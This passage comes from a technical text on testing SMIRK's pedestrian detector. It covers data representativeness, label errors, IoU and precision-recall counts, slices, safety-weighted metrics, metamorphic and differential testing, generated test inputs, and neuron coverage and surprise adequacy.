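| Men, 20 and over | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% | 66.7% |
| Women, 20 and over | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% | 33.3% |

How close is that match? Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, propose a way to put a number on it. They sort scenarios into $K$ categories and compare each category's share $s_k$ in the data with its share $t_k$ in real operation. One of their two measures is the total variation distance:

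$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|s_k - t_k|$$

It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two distributions have no category in common. It is also the largest difference in probability for any group of categories. For all of SMIRK's data and fatal accidents, the calculation is:

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\left(|0.125 - 0.12| + |0.50 - 0.57| + |0.375 - 0.31|\right) = 0.07$$

The distance is 0.11 from the Swedish population and 0.19 from all accidents. For the development data alone, it is 0.12 from fatal accidents, 0.28 from the population and 0.36 from all accidents. The result depends heavily on which part of the data one measures and which reference one uses, and none of the three references is obviously the right one. SMIRK will brake for anyone in its path, which is an argument for using the people who walk along country roads as the reference, but the consequences are worst in fatal accidents.

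Usually nobody knows the true shares $t_k$ either. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore estimate them from a prior guess and a limited number of observations:

$$\hat{t}_k = \frac{n_0 y_k + c_k}{n_0 + n}$$

Here $y_k$ is the guessed share of category $k$, $c_k$ is the number of times that category occurred in $n$ observations, and $n_0$ is the weight of the guess, measured in imaginary observations. Since the right weight is uncertain, they calculate the distance for a range of weights and report an interval.

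Suppose a team uses the population shares as its guess and then sees 20 pedestrians on country roads: 4 children, 6 men and 10 women. The distance from SMIRK's full data is 0.182 with $n_0 = 5$ and 0.155 with $n_0 = 20$. If the team sees 2,000 pedestrians in the same proportions, the distances are 0.200 and 0.199, so the guess has little effect. A wide interval suggests that the team needs more observations.

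Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' example is less helpful. They invented 1,600 scenarios in 32 categories and deliberately included extra bad weather, night driving and city roads, yet the distance from real operation is only 0.0011 to 0.0045. This distance roughly doubles whenever $n_0$ doubles, and would shrink to almost nothing without the guess. One would expect this if the "observations" were the 1,600 scenarios themselves, in which case the example compares the data with a slightly altered copy of itself.

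Even a sound measurement covers only the chosen categories. For example, SMIRK's pedestrians could match the accident statistics exactly but all wear the same few outfits. A small distance isn't always desirable, because testers often want more dangerous scenes than a typical drive would include.

### Why a simulator gives weak negative examples

A detector also has to learn what is not a pedestrian, normally from the rest of each image, since everything outside the labelled boxes is a negative example. Photographs of real roads contain signposts, bushes, bins and shadows without anyone planning for them. SMIRK's simulator contains only what a script puts there, and Borg and colleagues report that little besides the clouds varies between scenes.

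Images without pedestrians were added to the development data and make up 1.98% of it. Empty scenes account for 1.75% and images of a cylinder for 0.23%. Experiments on the validation part of the data showed that the cylinder images were essential, because without them the detector could not tell people from basic shapes.

If the detector needed cylinders to learn that cylinders aren't people, it might also need objects that the scripts leave out, such as scarecrows and road signs. The tests contain four other shapes, which is better than reusing the cylinder, but a cone is still a poor substitute for a deer or a mailbox. A low rate of false alarms on these images is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on a real road. Borg and colleagues leave open how to write data requirements for negative examples when the data come from a simulator.

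### What Axis found in the literature

In the Axis Communications project, Song and colleagues drew up 12 questions about testing and asked four practitioners and three researchers to rank them. "How to test the dataset?" came first, ahead of finding better accuracy measures and generating new tests. It had four parts: how to find wrong labels, how to judge whether the data cover enough situations, how to detect bias after splitting the data into training and test sets, and whether the data belong to the ODD.

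The researchers then went through the 180 papers from the three earlier reviews and marked 35 as possibly relevant to the top question, including any paper that at least one researcher voted for. After a closer reading, they kept only five. They excluded papers that generated new test data, tested how well a model fitted its data or dealt with deliberate attacks, as well as methods that didn't apply to images or to neural networks trained on labelled examples.

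The drop from 180 to five partly reflects these choices. A company with spreadsheets instead of video would have kept other papers, and the reviews' searches ended in 2019. Still, Axis could not directly apply any of the five. All five use trained networks to judge data. They include mutation testing and *surprise adequacy*, which measures how much a network's response to a new input differs from its responses to the training data. Another method predicts the next frame of a video and flags objects that it failed to predict.

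Axis's main objection was scale. Its data sets contain between 100,000 and 10 million images, mostly in full high definition, whereas many research papers use images of 32 by 32 pixels. A full high-definition image has about 2,000 times as many pixels. The practitioners also doubted that they could learn much about their own models from faults planted in models for such simple images. A method for finding rare cases could be very useful for the company's security cameras, but it has limited value for a people counter, which only has to be right on average and can miss one person in an unusual hat.

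Another team at Axis did try surprise adequacy to decide which additional images to collect. It chose a different method, partly because surprise adequacy was too slow to calculate for so much data. Geoff Pleiss and colleagues published that method in 2020. It was designed to identify mislabelled data, a task for which Song and colleagues had found no suitable technique among the 180 older papers.

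### Wrong and missing labels

Since then, researchers have measured how common label errors are in well-known data sets. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a collection of street scenes filmed from a car. They had several people mark everyone they could see, then collected at least 22 answers for each resulting box to establish whether it contained a real human and what that person was doing.

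The original labels contained 896 pedestrians. The new labels added 228 whom the original annotators had missed and another 156 whose original boxes were badly placed. The original labels missed or misplaced 18% of pedestrians under strict criteria and 49% under loose ones. The 18% is fairer, because the 49% includes people who appear tiny in the distance and people in areas that KITTI deliberately leaves unlabelled.

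The same group, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), extended the work to four data sets in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. When they counted every object, most of the errors they found were missing boxes. Among larger objects on which annotators clearly agreed, missing boxes amounted to 2.4% to 7.3% of the original labels, depending on the data set. Wrong categories were rare, at 1.2% or less.

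Better labels changed the test scores, sometimes drastically. On KITTI, the average precision of a YOLOv8 detector, a successor to SMIRK's model, fell from 74.7 to 26.7 out of 100. Average precision is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector not adapted to KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook YOLOv8, so the paper's conclusion that rankings stay largely stable clearly doesn't hold for KITTI. Much of YOLOv8's drop may come from the new labelling rules, since the model was trained on labels that leave some areas out.

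Software can help find label errors, though less than earlier tests suggested. In the 2026 comparison, three specialised methods all did worse than a simple one that lists the detections matching no label, with the most confident first. At its best setting on KITTI, the simple method found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its suggestions were right. Researchers had often tested the specialised methods on errors they had planted themselves. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025), which trains a detector on such artificial errors, acknowledges that these probably don't cover all the real ones.

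Missing labels can make a dangerous detector look safe. Suppose a test set shows 1,000 pedestrians and the annotators overlooked 100 of them. The detector finds 855 of the 900 labelled pedestrians, so its measured miss rate is 5%, within SMIRK's limit of 7%. But the overlooked pedestrians tend to be small or partly hidden, and the detector finds only 50 of them, so its true miss rate is 9.5%. The test also counts those 50 correct detections as false alarms. SMIRK avoids this problem because its labels come from simulation, but a version trained and tested on real photographs would not.

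In the 2025 study, the most careful procedure for correcting labels took almost four minutes of human time per box. The quickest check was to ask 11 people whether a box contained a pedestrian, which took about 38 seconds of their time in total. Penquitt and colleagues found that such low-quality checks introduced more errors than they removed.

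## Testing the model on held-out images

In a model test, the testers run the detector on labelled images not used in training and compare its boxes with the correct ones. A box almost never matches its label to the pixel, so someone has to decide how close it must be to be treated as correct. Borg and colleagues report that their team spent a lot of time agreeing on what the resulting counts meant.

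### How well a box has to fit

The usual measure of fit is *intersection over union* (IoU). It is the area that two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

Here $P$ is the detector's box and $G$ is the correct one. Suppose the correct box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the detector's box is also 20 pixels too low, the boxes share 2,400 pixels and together cover 5,600, so the IoU drops to 0.43.

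SMIRK's developers set the limit at 0.5 after looking at examples. The first box is therefore a *true positive*, or hit, and the second is a *false positive*, although anyone looking at the image would say the detector had found the pedestrian.

This happens with SMIRK images. In the one where a stray pixel probably stretches the correct box, the IoU is 0.3. In another, the detector drew a box much larger than the person, and the IoU is 0.4. Both count as false positives, but braking would be right if either person were in the car's path. To avoid confusion, Borg and colleagues use "false positive" only for the model and "ghost braking" for the car.

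A badly fitting box also counts against the detector twice. SMIRK's written definition of a miss (or *false negative*) is an image that contains a pedestrian but no predicted box. However, the hits and misses in the results add up exactly to the number of images with pedestrians, so the testers must have counted badly fitting boxes as misses too.

### Precision, recall and the missing fourth count

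Two ratios summarise these counts. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of pedestrians that it finds:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

The internal test data contain 139,526 images, of which 135,139 show a pedestrian. The detector had 134,948 hits ($TP$), 711 false positives ($FP$) and 191 misses ($FN$), which gives a precision of 99.5% and a recall of 99.9%. On the 208,884 images of the verification data, it had 198,457 hits, 990 false positives and 4,255 misses. Precision was again 99.5%, but recall fell to 97.9%.

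All these counts depend on a confidence threshold. The detector gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and SMIRK discards boxes that score below 0.448. A lower threshold would reduce misses but add false positives.

Many other classifiers have a fourth count, the *true negatives*, which are cases where the model correctly reports nothing. This count is needed to calculate the false positive rate, the share of negative cases that the model gets wrong. But Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022) point out in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* that any image has infinitely many places where a detector should not draw a box. The false positive rate is useless here because its denominator would be infinite, so SMIRK's requirement limits false positives per image instead.

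### SMIRK's results for the model alone

The car never moves in these images, so the testers used the distance to the pedestrian rather than the time to collision to decide which images mattered.

| Requirement | Limit | Internal test data | Verification data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits per image, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| Misses per image, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.28% | 0.18% |
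| False positives per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.21% |
| Largest position error, within 80 m | at most 50 cm | 12.7 cm | 12.8 cm |

Borg and colleagues calculated the first row by dividing the hits by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so it is not recall. Even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.1% on the internal data and 96.3% on the verification data, and adding about 3,600 empty images to the internal set would have lowered its score below the required 93%. Of the images that show a pedestrian within 80 metres, SMIRK's detector found 99.8% in the internal data and 99.9% in the verification data.

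The model easily met the requirement on misses but failed the one on false positives. The developers had chosen the 0.448 threshold because it gave 0.1% false positives per image on the validation part of the development data. The only shape in those data was the cylinder, which also appeared in the training data. On the internal test data, which contained cones and spheres, the false-positive rate was four times as high.

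The model's miss rate was well below the limit, so the developers could have tried a higher threshold. They kept 0.448 and relied on the safety cage, which rejected all the shapes and brought false positives below the limit.

### What the false positive figure conceals

Only a tiny fraction of the test images show a shape, so dividing by all images understates the problem. The published tables allow a better estimate. In each test set, the images of men, women and children add up to 1,000 fewer than the total. Each set has two shapes with 20 scenarios each, so the missing 1,000 must be the shape images, at 25 per scenario. By the same reasoning, 708 of these show a shape within 80 metres. They account for 428 of the 444 false positives within 80 metres in the internal data, and 306 of the 330 in the verification data.

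The detector therefore mistook the shape for a person in about 60% of the relevant internal images and 43% of the verification images. These rates are more informative about ghost braking than 0.42% and 0.21%, because SMIRK uses its camera only after the radar has found something ahead. The relevant question is then how often the detector calls a cone a pedestrian when a cone is present. True negatives do exist for this question, namely the images of shapes in which the detector drew no box.

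Borg and colleagues attribute the 330 false positives in the verification data to pyramids and children in roughly equal shares, but their tables allow for only five false positives involving children within 80 metres. The description fits the 990 false positives at all distances, 512 of which involve children, so they probably applied it to the wrong total. The difference matters for safety because a loose box around a distant child is harmless, whereas a box around a pyramid could cause ghost braking.

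### Slices

A *slice* is a subset of the test data whose members share some property, and testers calculate the same measures for each slice as for the whole. SMIRK's testers chose eight slices: near, far, running, walking and occluded pedestrians, and men, women and children. They based the choice partly on what they knew about the technology and partly on fairness.

Overall recall is an average of the slices' recall, weighted by size, so a small slice barely affects it. SMIRK's "occluded" pedestrians, who touch the edge of the image, are the clearest case:

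| Recall of the model alone | Internal test data | Verification data |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 0.999 | 0.979 |
| Occluded pedestrians | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Men | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Women | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Children | none in the data | 0.939 |

The internal data contain only 778 images of occluded pedestrians, but these produced 169 of the 191 misses. If the detector had missed all 778, overall recall would still have been 99.4%.

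These misses could be dangerous. With SMIRK's 45-degree camera, a person at the edge of the image and 10 metres ahead is only about 4 metres to the side, and could be about to step in front of the car. But someone walking into view touches the edge for a few frames at most, so a detector that finds them a moment later has lost little time. Counting misses in single images can't distinguish a brief delay from a lasting failure, so SMIRK also has a requirement on consecutive frames.

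The verification data had a different problem. Children account for 4,126 of the 4,255 misses, and nearly all of these children were far away. With the safety cage on, the component missed 0.6% of the children within 80 metres and 24% of those beyond. This problem did not show up in the slice for far pedestrians, which contains only 45 misses. The slice is defined as everyone at least 50 metres away, but the image counts suggest that it stops at 80 metres.

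The detector did well on children at close range, so the small size of distant children in the image is a likelier cause of the misses than the absence of children from the training data. By the camera's specifications, a child 1.2 metres tall is about 12 pixels high and perhaps 4 pixels wide at 90 metres. If the detector's box is the right size but 2 pixels too far to one side, the IoU is 0.33 and the child counts as missed. For up to 512 of the 4,126 missed children, the detector had drawn a box that didn't fit well enough.

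Borg and colleagues treat distances beyond 80 metres as outside the ODD. This is reasonable for a child who stands still or crosses the road, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in the 4 seconds before a collision. But the ODD also includes pedestrians who run towards the car at almost 15 km/h. The two then approach each other at up to 23.6 metres per second, so the 4-second threshold is about 94 metres away. If the detector finds such a child only at 80 metres, the car has around 0.6 seconds less to brake.

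Testing on slices finds only the weaknesses that someone thought to look for. The original list did not include "distant children", and the testers found that slice because the figure for all children was low enough to need explaining. If a model failed only on running children at the edge of the image, the results for every slice on SMIRK's list might still look acceptable.

### Why independent testers and untouched data matter

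Semcon, an engineering company, led the development of the model that Infotiv's engineers then tested. By release, the developers had used both the validation data and the internal test data, which gave them several chances to fit their decisions to these images, even unintentionally. Borg and colleagues state that nobody used the verification data in any way during development.

SMIRK's results show how much error rates can rise on new data. The share of false positives rose from 0.1% on the validation images, which the developers had used for tuning, to 0.42% on the internal test data. The share of missed pedestrians, at all distances, rose from 0.14% on the internal test data to 2.1% on the verification data. The validation results alone would not have revealed the model's errors with cones and distant children.

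Most of this came from the new figures and shapes, and the developers could have found it themselves with the same images. Independent testers are useful mainly for judgements such as choosing the slices or deciding whether a false positive on a distant child matters. Infotiv's independence was also limited, since it belonged to the same project and its engineers co-wrote the paper. The misattributed false positives show why it also helps to publish the full tables, so that outsiders can recheck them.

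### Whether average precision suits safety

Researchers often reduce all of this to a single number. *Average precision* (AP) combines precision and recall over a range of confidence thresholds. Ceccarelli and Montecchi calculate it as a sum over the thresholds:

$$AP = \sum_k P_k\,(R_k - R_{k-1})$$

The thresholds run from strictest to most lenient. At threshold $k$, the detector has precision $P_k$ and recall $R_k$, and $R_0$ is 0. Suppose a detector finds half of the pedestrians with no false positives at a strict threshold, has a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.9 at a medium one, and has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6 at a lenient one. Its average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.83. *Mean average precision* (mAP) averages this over several kinds of object, and sometimes over several minimum requirements for how well a box must fit.

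The measure is common. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) found it in 27 of the 107 studies that compared perception in simulation and reality, slightly fewer than the 30 that used plain detection accuracy. *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) gives a good reason for using it: users differ in how many false alarms they accept and will set their own thresholds, so a researcher who doesn't know the application should summarise performance across all thresholds.

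A carmaker knows the application, and the car runs at one threshold, so average precision can mislead. SMIRK's detector had an average precision of 0.9942 on both the internal test data and the verification data, although the share of missed pedestrians was 15 times as high on the verification data. The detector probably drew boxes around many of the distant children, but with a confidence below the threshold of 0.448. Such boxes count towards average precision, but SMIRK ignores them.

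Average precision is easier to defend as a way to choose between candidate models before anyone has set a threshold, which is how SMIRK's developers used it. The default selection rule in YOLOv5 gives 10% of the weight to average precision at an IoU of 0.5 and 90% to its average over ten IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95. They used only the first part because it is easier to interpret, so their choice did not reward very tight boxes. For safety evidence, it makes more sense to report counts at the threshold in use. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) reports mean average precision along with hits, misses and false positives at a fixed threshold, to show how the detector would behave in use. It treats recall as more critical than precision for vulnerable road users, because missing one is worse than a false alarm.

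### Weighting errors by their danger

Even at a fixed threshold, ordinary recall gives a pedestrian 10 metres ahead the same weight as one walking away at a distance of 70 metres. SMIRK's limits of 50 and 80 metres correct this only crudely, because they give each pedestrian a weight of one or zero. Several groups have proposed finer corrections.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi give each object three scores between 0 and 1, which are higher the nearer it is ($\kappa_d$), the closer it will pass ($\kappa_r$) and the sooner it will do so ($\kappa_t$). They combine the three into one weight:

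$$\kappa = 1 - (1 - \kappa_d)(1 - \kappa_r)(1 - \kappa_t)$$

Recall then becomes the share of the total weight that the detector finds. If three pedestrians have weights of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, a detector that misses only the first has an ordinary recall of 67% but a weighted recall of 25%, assuming it estimates the positions and speeds of the other two correctly.

They tested nine detectors on cars in nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, with 1,500 settings for the distances and times at which an object stops mattering. With the strictest rule for matching boxes, the weighted ranking differed from the ranking by average precision in 567 settings. With the most lenient rule, it differed in 1,425. The leading detectors were almost tied on average precision, so a small change in score could reorder them. In one example, the top two scored 0.837 and 0.835 on average precision, and 0.877 and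 0.881 on the weighted version. The choice of settings is also a weakness, because a company could pick the one that favours its own detector.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure errors in physical units. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking that the car would have needed to avoid it. If the object stands still, the formula reduces to

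$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d - vt)}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $d$ the distance and $t$ the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. If a car at SMIRK's top speed overlooks a standing pedestrian until 60 metres, it has to brake at 3.5 metres per second squared. If it overlooks the pedestrian until 30 metres, it needs 7.8, close to a full emergency stop. For false positives, they add up the speed that the car would lose by braking for something that isn't there.

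Kaul and colleagues tried this on cars and trucks, not pedestrians, and found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The remaining errors are not all dangerous either. Their collision check does not account for lanes and keeps 98% of missed objects as possible collisions. About 90% of the missed cars they rated critical on the nuScenes dataset were not in the vehicle's path. They recommend the method for finding failures worth examining, but explicitly not for safety certification.

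Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, instead judge a predicted box by whether it covers the whole object as seen from the car and places it no farther away than it really is. By this standard, making the box too large is a minor error. SMIRK's oversized box with an IoU of 0.4 would get full marks for coverage if it contained the whole person.

In simulated driving, the correlation with the collision rate was 0.70 for mean average precision and 0.93 for a combined score that includes their measure. The same group designed the measure and ran the comparison, so an independent repetition would be useful. They also trained a driving model to put more weight on the near side of each object. On recorded drives, the collision rate of its planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its standard detection score also fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a team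 that selected models by that score would have rejected the safer one.

For an emergency brake like SMIRK, the most natural measure may be the one in *CarlaNCAP* (2025). It counts a collision as avoided if the detector finds the pedestrian in at least three consecutive frames and early enough for the car to stop at a braking rate of 7.72 metres per second squared. This measure rewards timely detection directly and needs no weights, but it does not account for braking for cones.

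The other proposals all need a rule for deciding which objects are critical, and there is no standard one. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) compares existing rules on simulated accidents. Time to collision, which SMIRK also uses, identified only 3% of the critical pedestrians, though nearly all the pedestrians it flagged were critical. A related rule based on the time left for evasive action identified 97%, but fewer than one in ten of the pedestrians it flagged were critical. The paper's own rule for pedestrians identified 45%. The 3% is so low partly because the paper defines "critical" cautiously, counting any pedestrian who could reach the car's path by suddenly changing direction.

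Classifiers trained on the same data gave them much better results for all road users combined. However, they chose each classifier's decision threshold to get the best score on the test set, so that score is probably too optimistic.

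## Generated test inputs, missing oracles and measures of adequacy

The pyramids in SMIRK's verification data revealed a weakness because someone thought to include them. Software can generate test images that nobody thought of, and in far greater numbers. But a generated image may lack a reliable label or show something the system never has to handle, and it is hard to tell when a set of such images is thorough enough.

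### Checking answers without labels

*Metamorphic testing* replaces the label with a rule about how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. SMIRK's images are 752 pixels wide. If the detector draws a box from column 200 to 240 and a tester mirrors the image, the new box should run from column 512 to 552. If the detector finds nobody in the mirrored image, the tester knows that at least one of its two answers is wrong without having to label either image.

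Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) used this idea in DeepTest, a tool for testing networks that steer a car. It alters road images in nine ways, including brightness changes, blurring, fog, rain, rotation and sideways shifts. It then checks the network's steering against rules, for example that a car should behave similarly under different lighting. The tool found thousands of errors in three of the best networks from a driving competition held by Udacity, an online school.

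Some rules raise false alarms. If a tester shifts a road image sideways, the car appears to have drifted in its lane, and a good driver would steer back. A test that expects the steering angle to stay the same then reports a false error. With SMIRK, the shift could push a pedestrian out of the picture, and drawing no box would be correct. Testers can allow small differences in the output, but a wide tolerance also hides real errors.

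A metamorphic test can also miss errors. If the detector misses the pedestrian in both the original and the mirrored image, the two answers agree and the test passes. In Barr and colleagues' terms, this oracle is neither sound nor complete, since it accepts some wrong behaviour and rejects some correct behaviour.

*Differential testing* compares several models on the same input. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) applied it to neural networks in *DeepXplore*. They argued that if one self-driving car turns left where the others turn right, one of them is probably wrong. To test pedestrian detection this way, a tester would run three detectors on the same image. If two box a person at the roadside and the third draws no box, someone should look at the image.

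However, the detector that disagrees with the others may be right. Suppose the image shows a traffic cone, and two of the detectors were trained on data without cones or similar shapes. Both classify the cone as a pedestrian, so a majority vote marks the only correct detector as wrong.

Agreement doesn't prove much either, because models that learned from the same images tend to make the same mistakes. If three detectors each missed 2% of pedestrians independently, all three would miss the same person only 8 times in a million, but three detectors trained on SMIRK's three adult figures could easily all miss a distant child. Differential testing is therefore most useful for choosing which images a person should label, and much less useful as a substitute for labels.

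### Searching for inputs that cause errors

DeepXplore doesn't wait for models to disagree but changes an image until they do. It starts from an unlabelled image on which the models agree, such as a red car that two classifiers both recognise. In simplified form, it then looks for an image $x$ that maximises

$$J(x) = F_1(x) - \lambda F_2(x) + \mu\, a(x)$$

where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the probabilities that the two models assign to "car", and $a(x)$ is the activation of a neuron that earlier tests left inactive. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the balance between the goals. The program calculates how $J$ depends on each pixel, moves every pixel a little in the direction that increases $J$, and repeats this until only one model still answers "car". Training uses almost the same calculation, except that it keeps the image fixed and changes the network's weights.

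The last term is there because a search for disagreement alone may keep finding the same underlying fault. Users can add constraints, such as allowing only the lighting to change. In one example, a steering network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker copy.

Pei and colleagues tested 15 models on five data sets and found, on average, one error-causing input per second on an ordinary laptop. Gradient search is still a very efficient way to make a network fail, but the failures may not matter. Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that changes to individual pixels mostly imitate a malicious attacker. Outside an attack, many of these images would come only from a broken camera, so they are better for testing security than for testing normal operation.

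Newer generators use a model trained to produce realistic images. A variational autoencoder (VAE), a relative of the network in SMIRK's safety cage, rebuilds images from short lists of numbers called latent vectors. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image. In all three, a small change to the latent vector can change a pose or colour instead of adding specks.

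Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared the three under the same search procedure. It breeds latent vectors over many rounds and keeps those whose images score lowest on

$$\text{fitness}(x) = p_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} p_i(x)$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the classifier's confidence in class $i$. If the classifier gives the expected class 0.6 and the runner-up 0.3, the fitness is 0.3. Below zero, the classifier gives a different answer from the expected one. VAEs were good enough for handwritten digits, but on more complex photographs diffusion models produced up to 80% more test images that people judged valid and correctly labelled.

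In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) attach a small network to a diffusion model and adjust it separately for each test until the image makes the tested system fail. They found 20% to 100% more relevant failures than earlier generators in a similar running time, and people rated the images up to 90% more realistic. The method also works on object detectors, but it uses only the five most confident detections because spreading the search over thousands of candidate boxes weakens it. On a busy street, those five may not include a distant pedestrian who is relevant to the test.

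### When a generated image is a valid test

Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person can confidently give it a label from the task's domain. A photograph of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier, although the classifier will still assign it an animal label. An ordinary program can reject unsuitable inputs, such as a negative number passed to a square-root function, but a network accepts any image of the right size.

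Safety evidence needs a stricter definition of validity, under which an image must lie within the operational design domain (ODD) and have a correct label. People can recognise a pedestrian in light rain, so DeepTest's rainy images can be valid in Riccio and Tonella's sense. But SMIRK's ODD includes only clear weather, so missing that pedestrian wouldn't violate any of its requirements.

Generated images can have wrong labels, because most generators start from an image with a known label and assume that their changes preserve it. To test this assumption, Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on three classification tasks, collected images on which the classifier's answer differed from the expected label, and had two people judge each image. The table shows the results for photographs of house numbers. The last column is the product of the two before it.

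| Generator | Method | Valid | Label preserved, among valid images | Usable as tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Changes lighting or patches of pixels | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| DLFuzz | Adds slight noise to pixels | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| Feature Perturbations | Alters a generative model's early layers | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| Sinvad | Alters the latent vector | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| DeepJanus | Redraws the digit from an outline | 61% | 9% | 5% |

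Sinvad's images mostly looked like real house numbers, but they usually didn't match the expected label. If the tool turns a 7 into a convincing 1 and the classifier outputs "1", the tool reports an error although the classifier is right. The figures exclude the quarter to a third of images on which the two assessors disagreed. The generators preserved at least 83% of labels on larger photographs of everyday objects, but this was measured on only 20 images per tool.

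Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validity checks that work much like the autoencoder in SMIRK's safety cage. Their results matched human judgments 78% of the time. However, they rejected about two thirds of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, most of which people could read, because the backgrounds weren't perfectly black. They accepted all the photographs of everyday objects, including images that people found meaningless. Such a check measures resemblance to the training data rather than validity. A team that filtered generated images through SMIRK's safety cage might throw out valid images of unfamiliar pedestrians, which are the ones most worth testing.

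SMIRK's scripted images avoid most of these problems, and similar scripts can generate whole driving scenarios. Generative models offer more variety, but someone has to check a sample of their output by hand.

### Neuron coverage

An *adequacy criterion* is a rule or measure for deciding whether a set of tests is thorough enough. For conventional code, the simplest is statement coverage, the share of statements that at least one test executes. If a program contains a special case for speeds above 70 km/h and no test exceeds that speed, the code for that case never runs and statement coverage stays below 100%. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 prescribes such criteria, with stricter ones for components whose failure is more dangerous (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020, *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*).

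Statement coverage is useless for a neural network, because almost every input runs the same code. Pei and colleagues found that for most of their systems a single random input covered 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. They therefore proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold:

$$NC(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n, x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

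Here $T$ is the set of tests, $N$ is the set of neurons, $t$ is the threshold, and $\text{out}(n,x)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ on input $x$, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within each layer.

A toy network shows how this works. Its inputs are the height $h$ and width $w$ of a shape, both between 0 and 1, and it has three hidden neurons:

$$n_1 = \max(0, h - w), \quad n_2 = \max(0, w - h), \quad n_3 = \max(0, h + w - 1)$$

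Neuron $n_1$ responds to tall shapes, $n_2$ to wide ones and $n_3$ to large ones. The network reports a pedestrian if $n_1 + n_3 - n_2$ is above 0.5.

| Test | $h$ | $w$ | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Pedestrian |
| Low box | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | Nothing |
| Pedestrian with outstretched arms | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Pedestrian |

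After rescaling, the active neuron in each row has the value 1 and the others 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the first test alone covers one of the three hidden neurons, or 33%. All three tests together cover 100%, and the network's output is correct for each test.

A traffic cone with $h = 0.8$ and $w = 0.2$ gives a sum of 0.6, so the network wrongly reports a pedestrian. But the cone activates only $n_1$, which the first test already covered. A tester guided by neuron coverage has no reason to add the cone, because the measure counts which neurons respond, regardless of whether the answer is right.

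Measured coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that unaltered test images achieved 95% coverage of a 56-layer image classifier with a threshold of 0, but 1.3% with a threshold of 0.75. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs achieved nearly full coverage, and reports that unusual errors had yet to be found at that point.

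### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compare each test with the training data instead. They record the activations of a set of neurons as a list, the *activation trace* $\alpha(x)$. One version estimates how densely the traces of the training inputs lie around that of a new input, $\hat{f}(x)$, and defines surprise as $-\log \hat{f}(x)$. The other, for classifiers, is a ratio of distances:

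$$DSA(x) = \frac{\lVert \alpha(x) - \alpha(x_a) \rVert}{\lVert \alpha(x_a) - \alpha(x_b) \rVert}$$

Here $x_a$ is the training input whose trace is nearest to that of $x$ among those the network puts in the same class as $x$, and $x_b$ is the training input from any other class whose trace is nearest to that of $x_a$.

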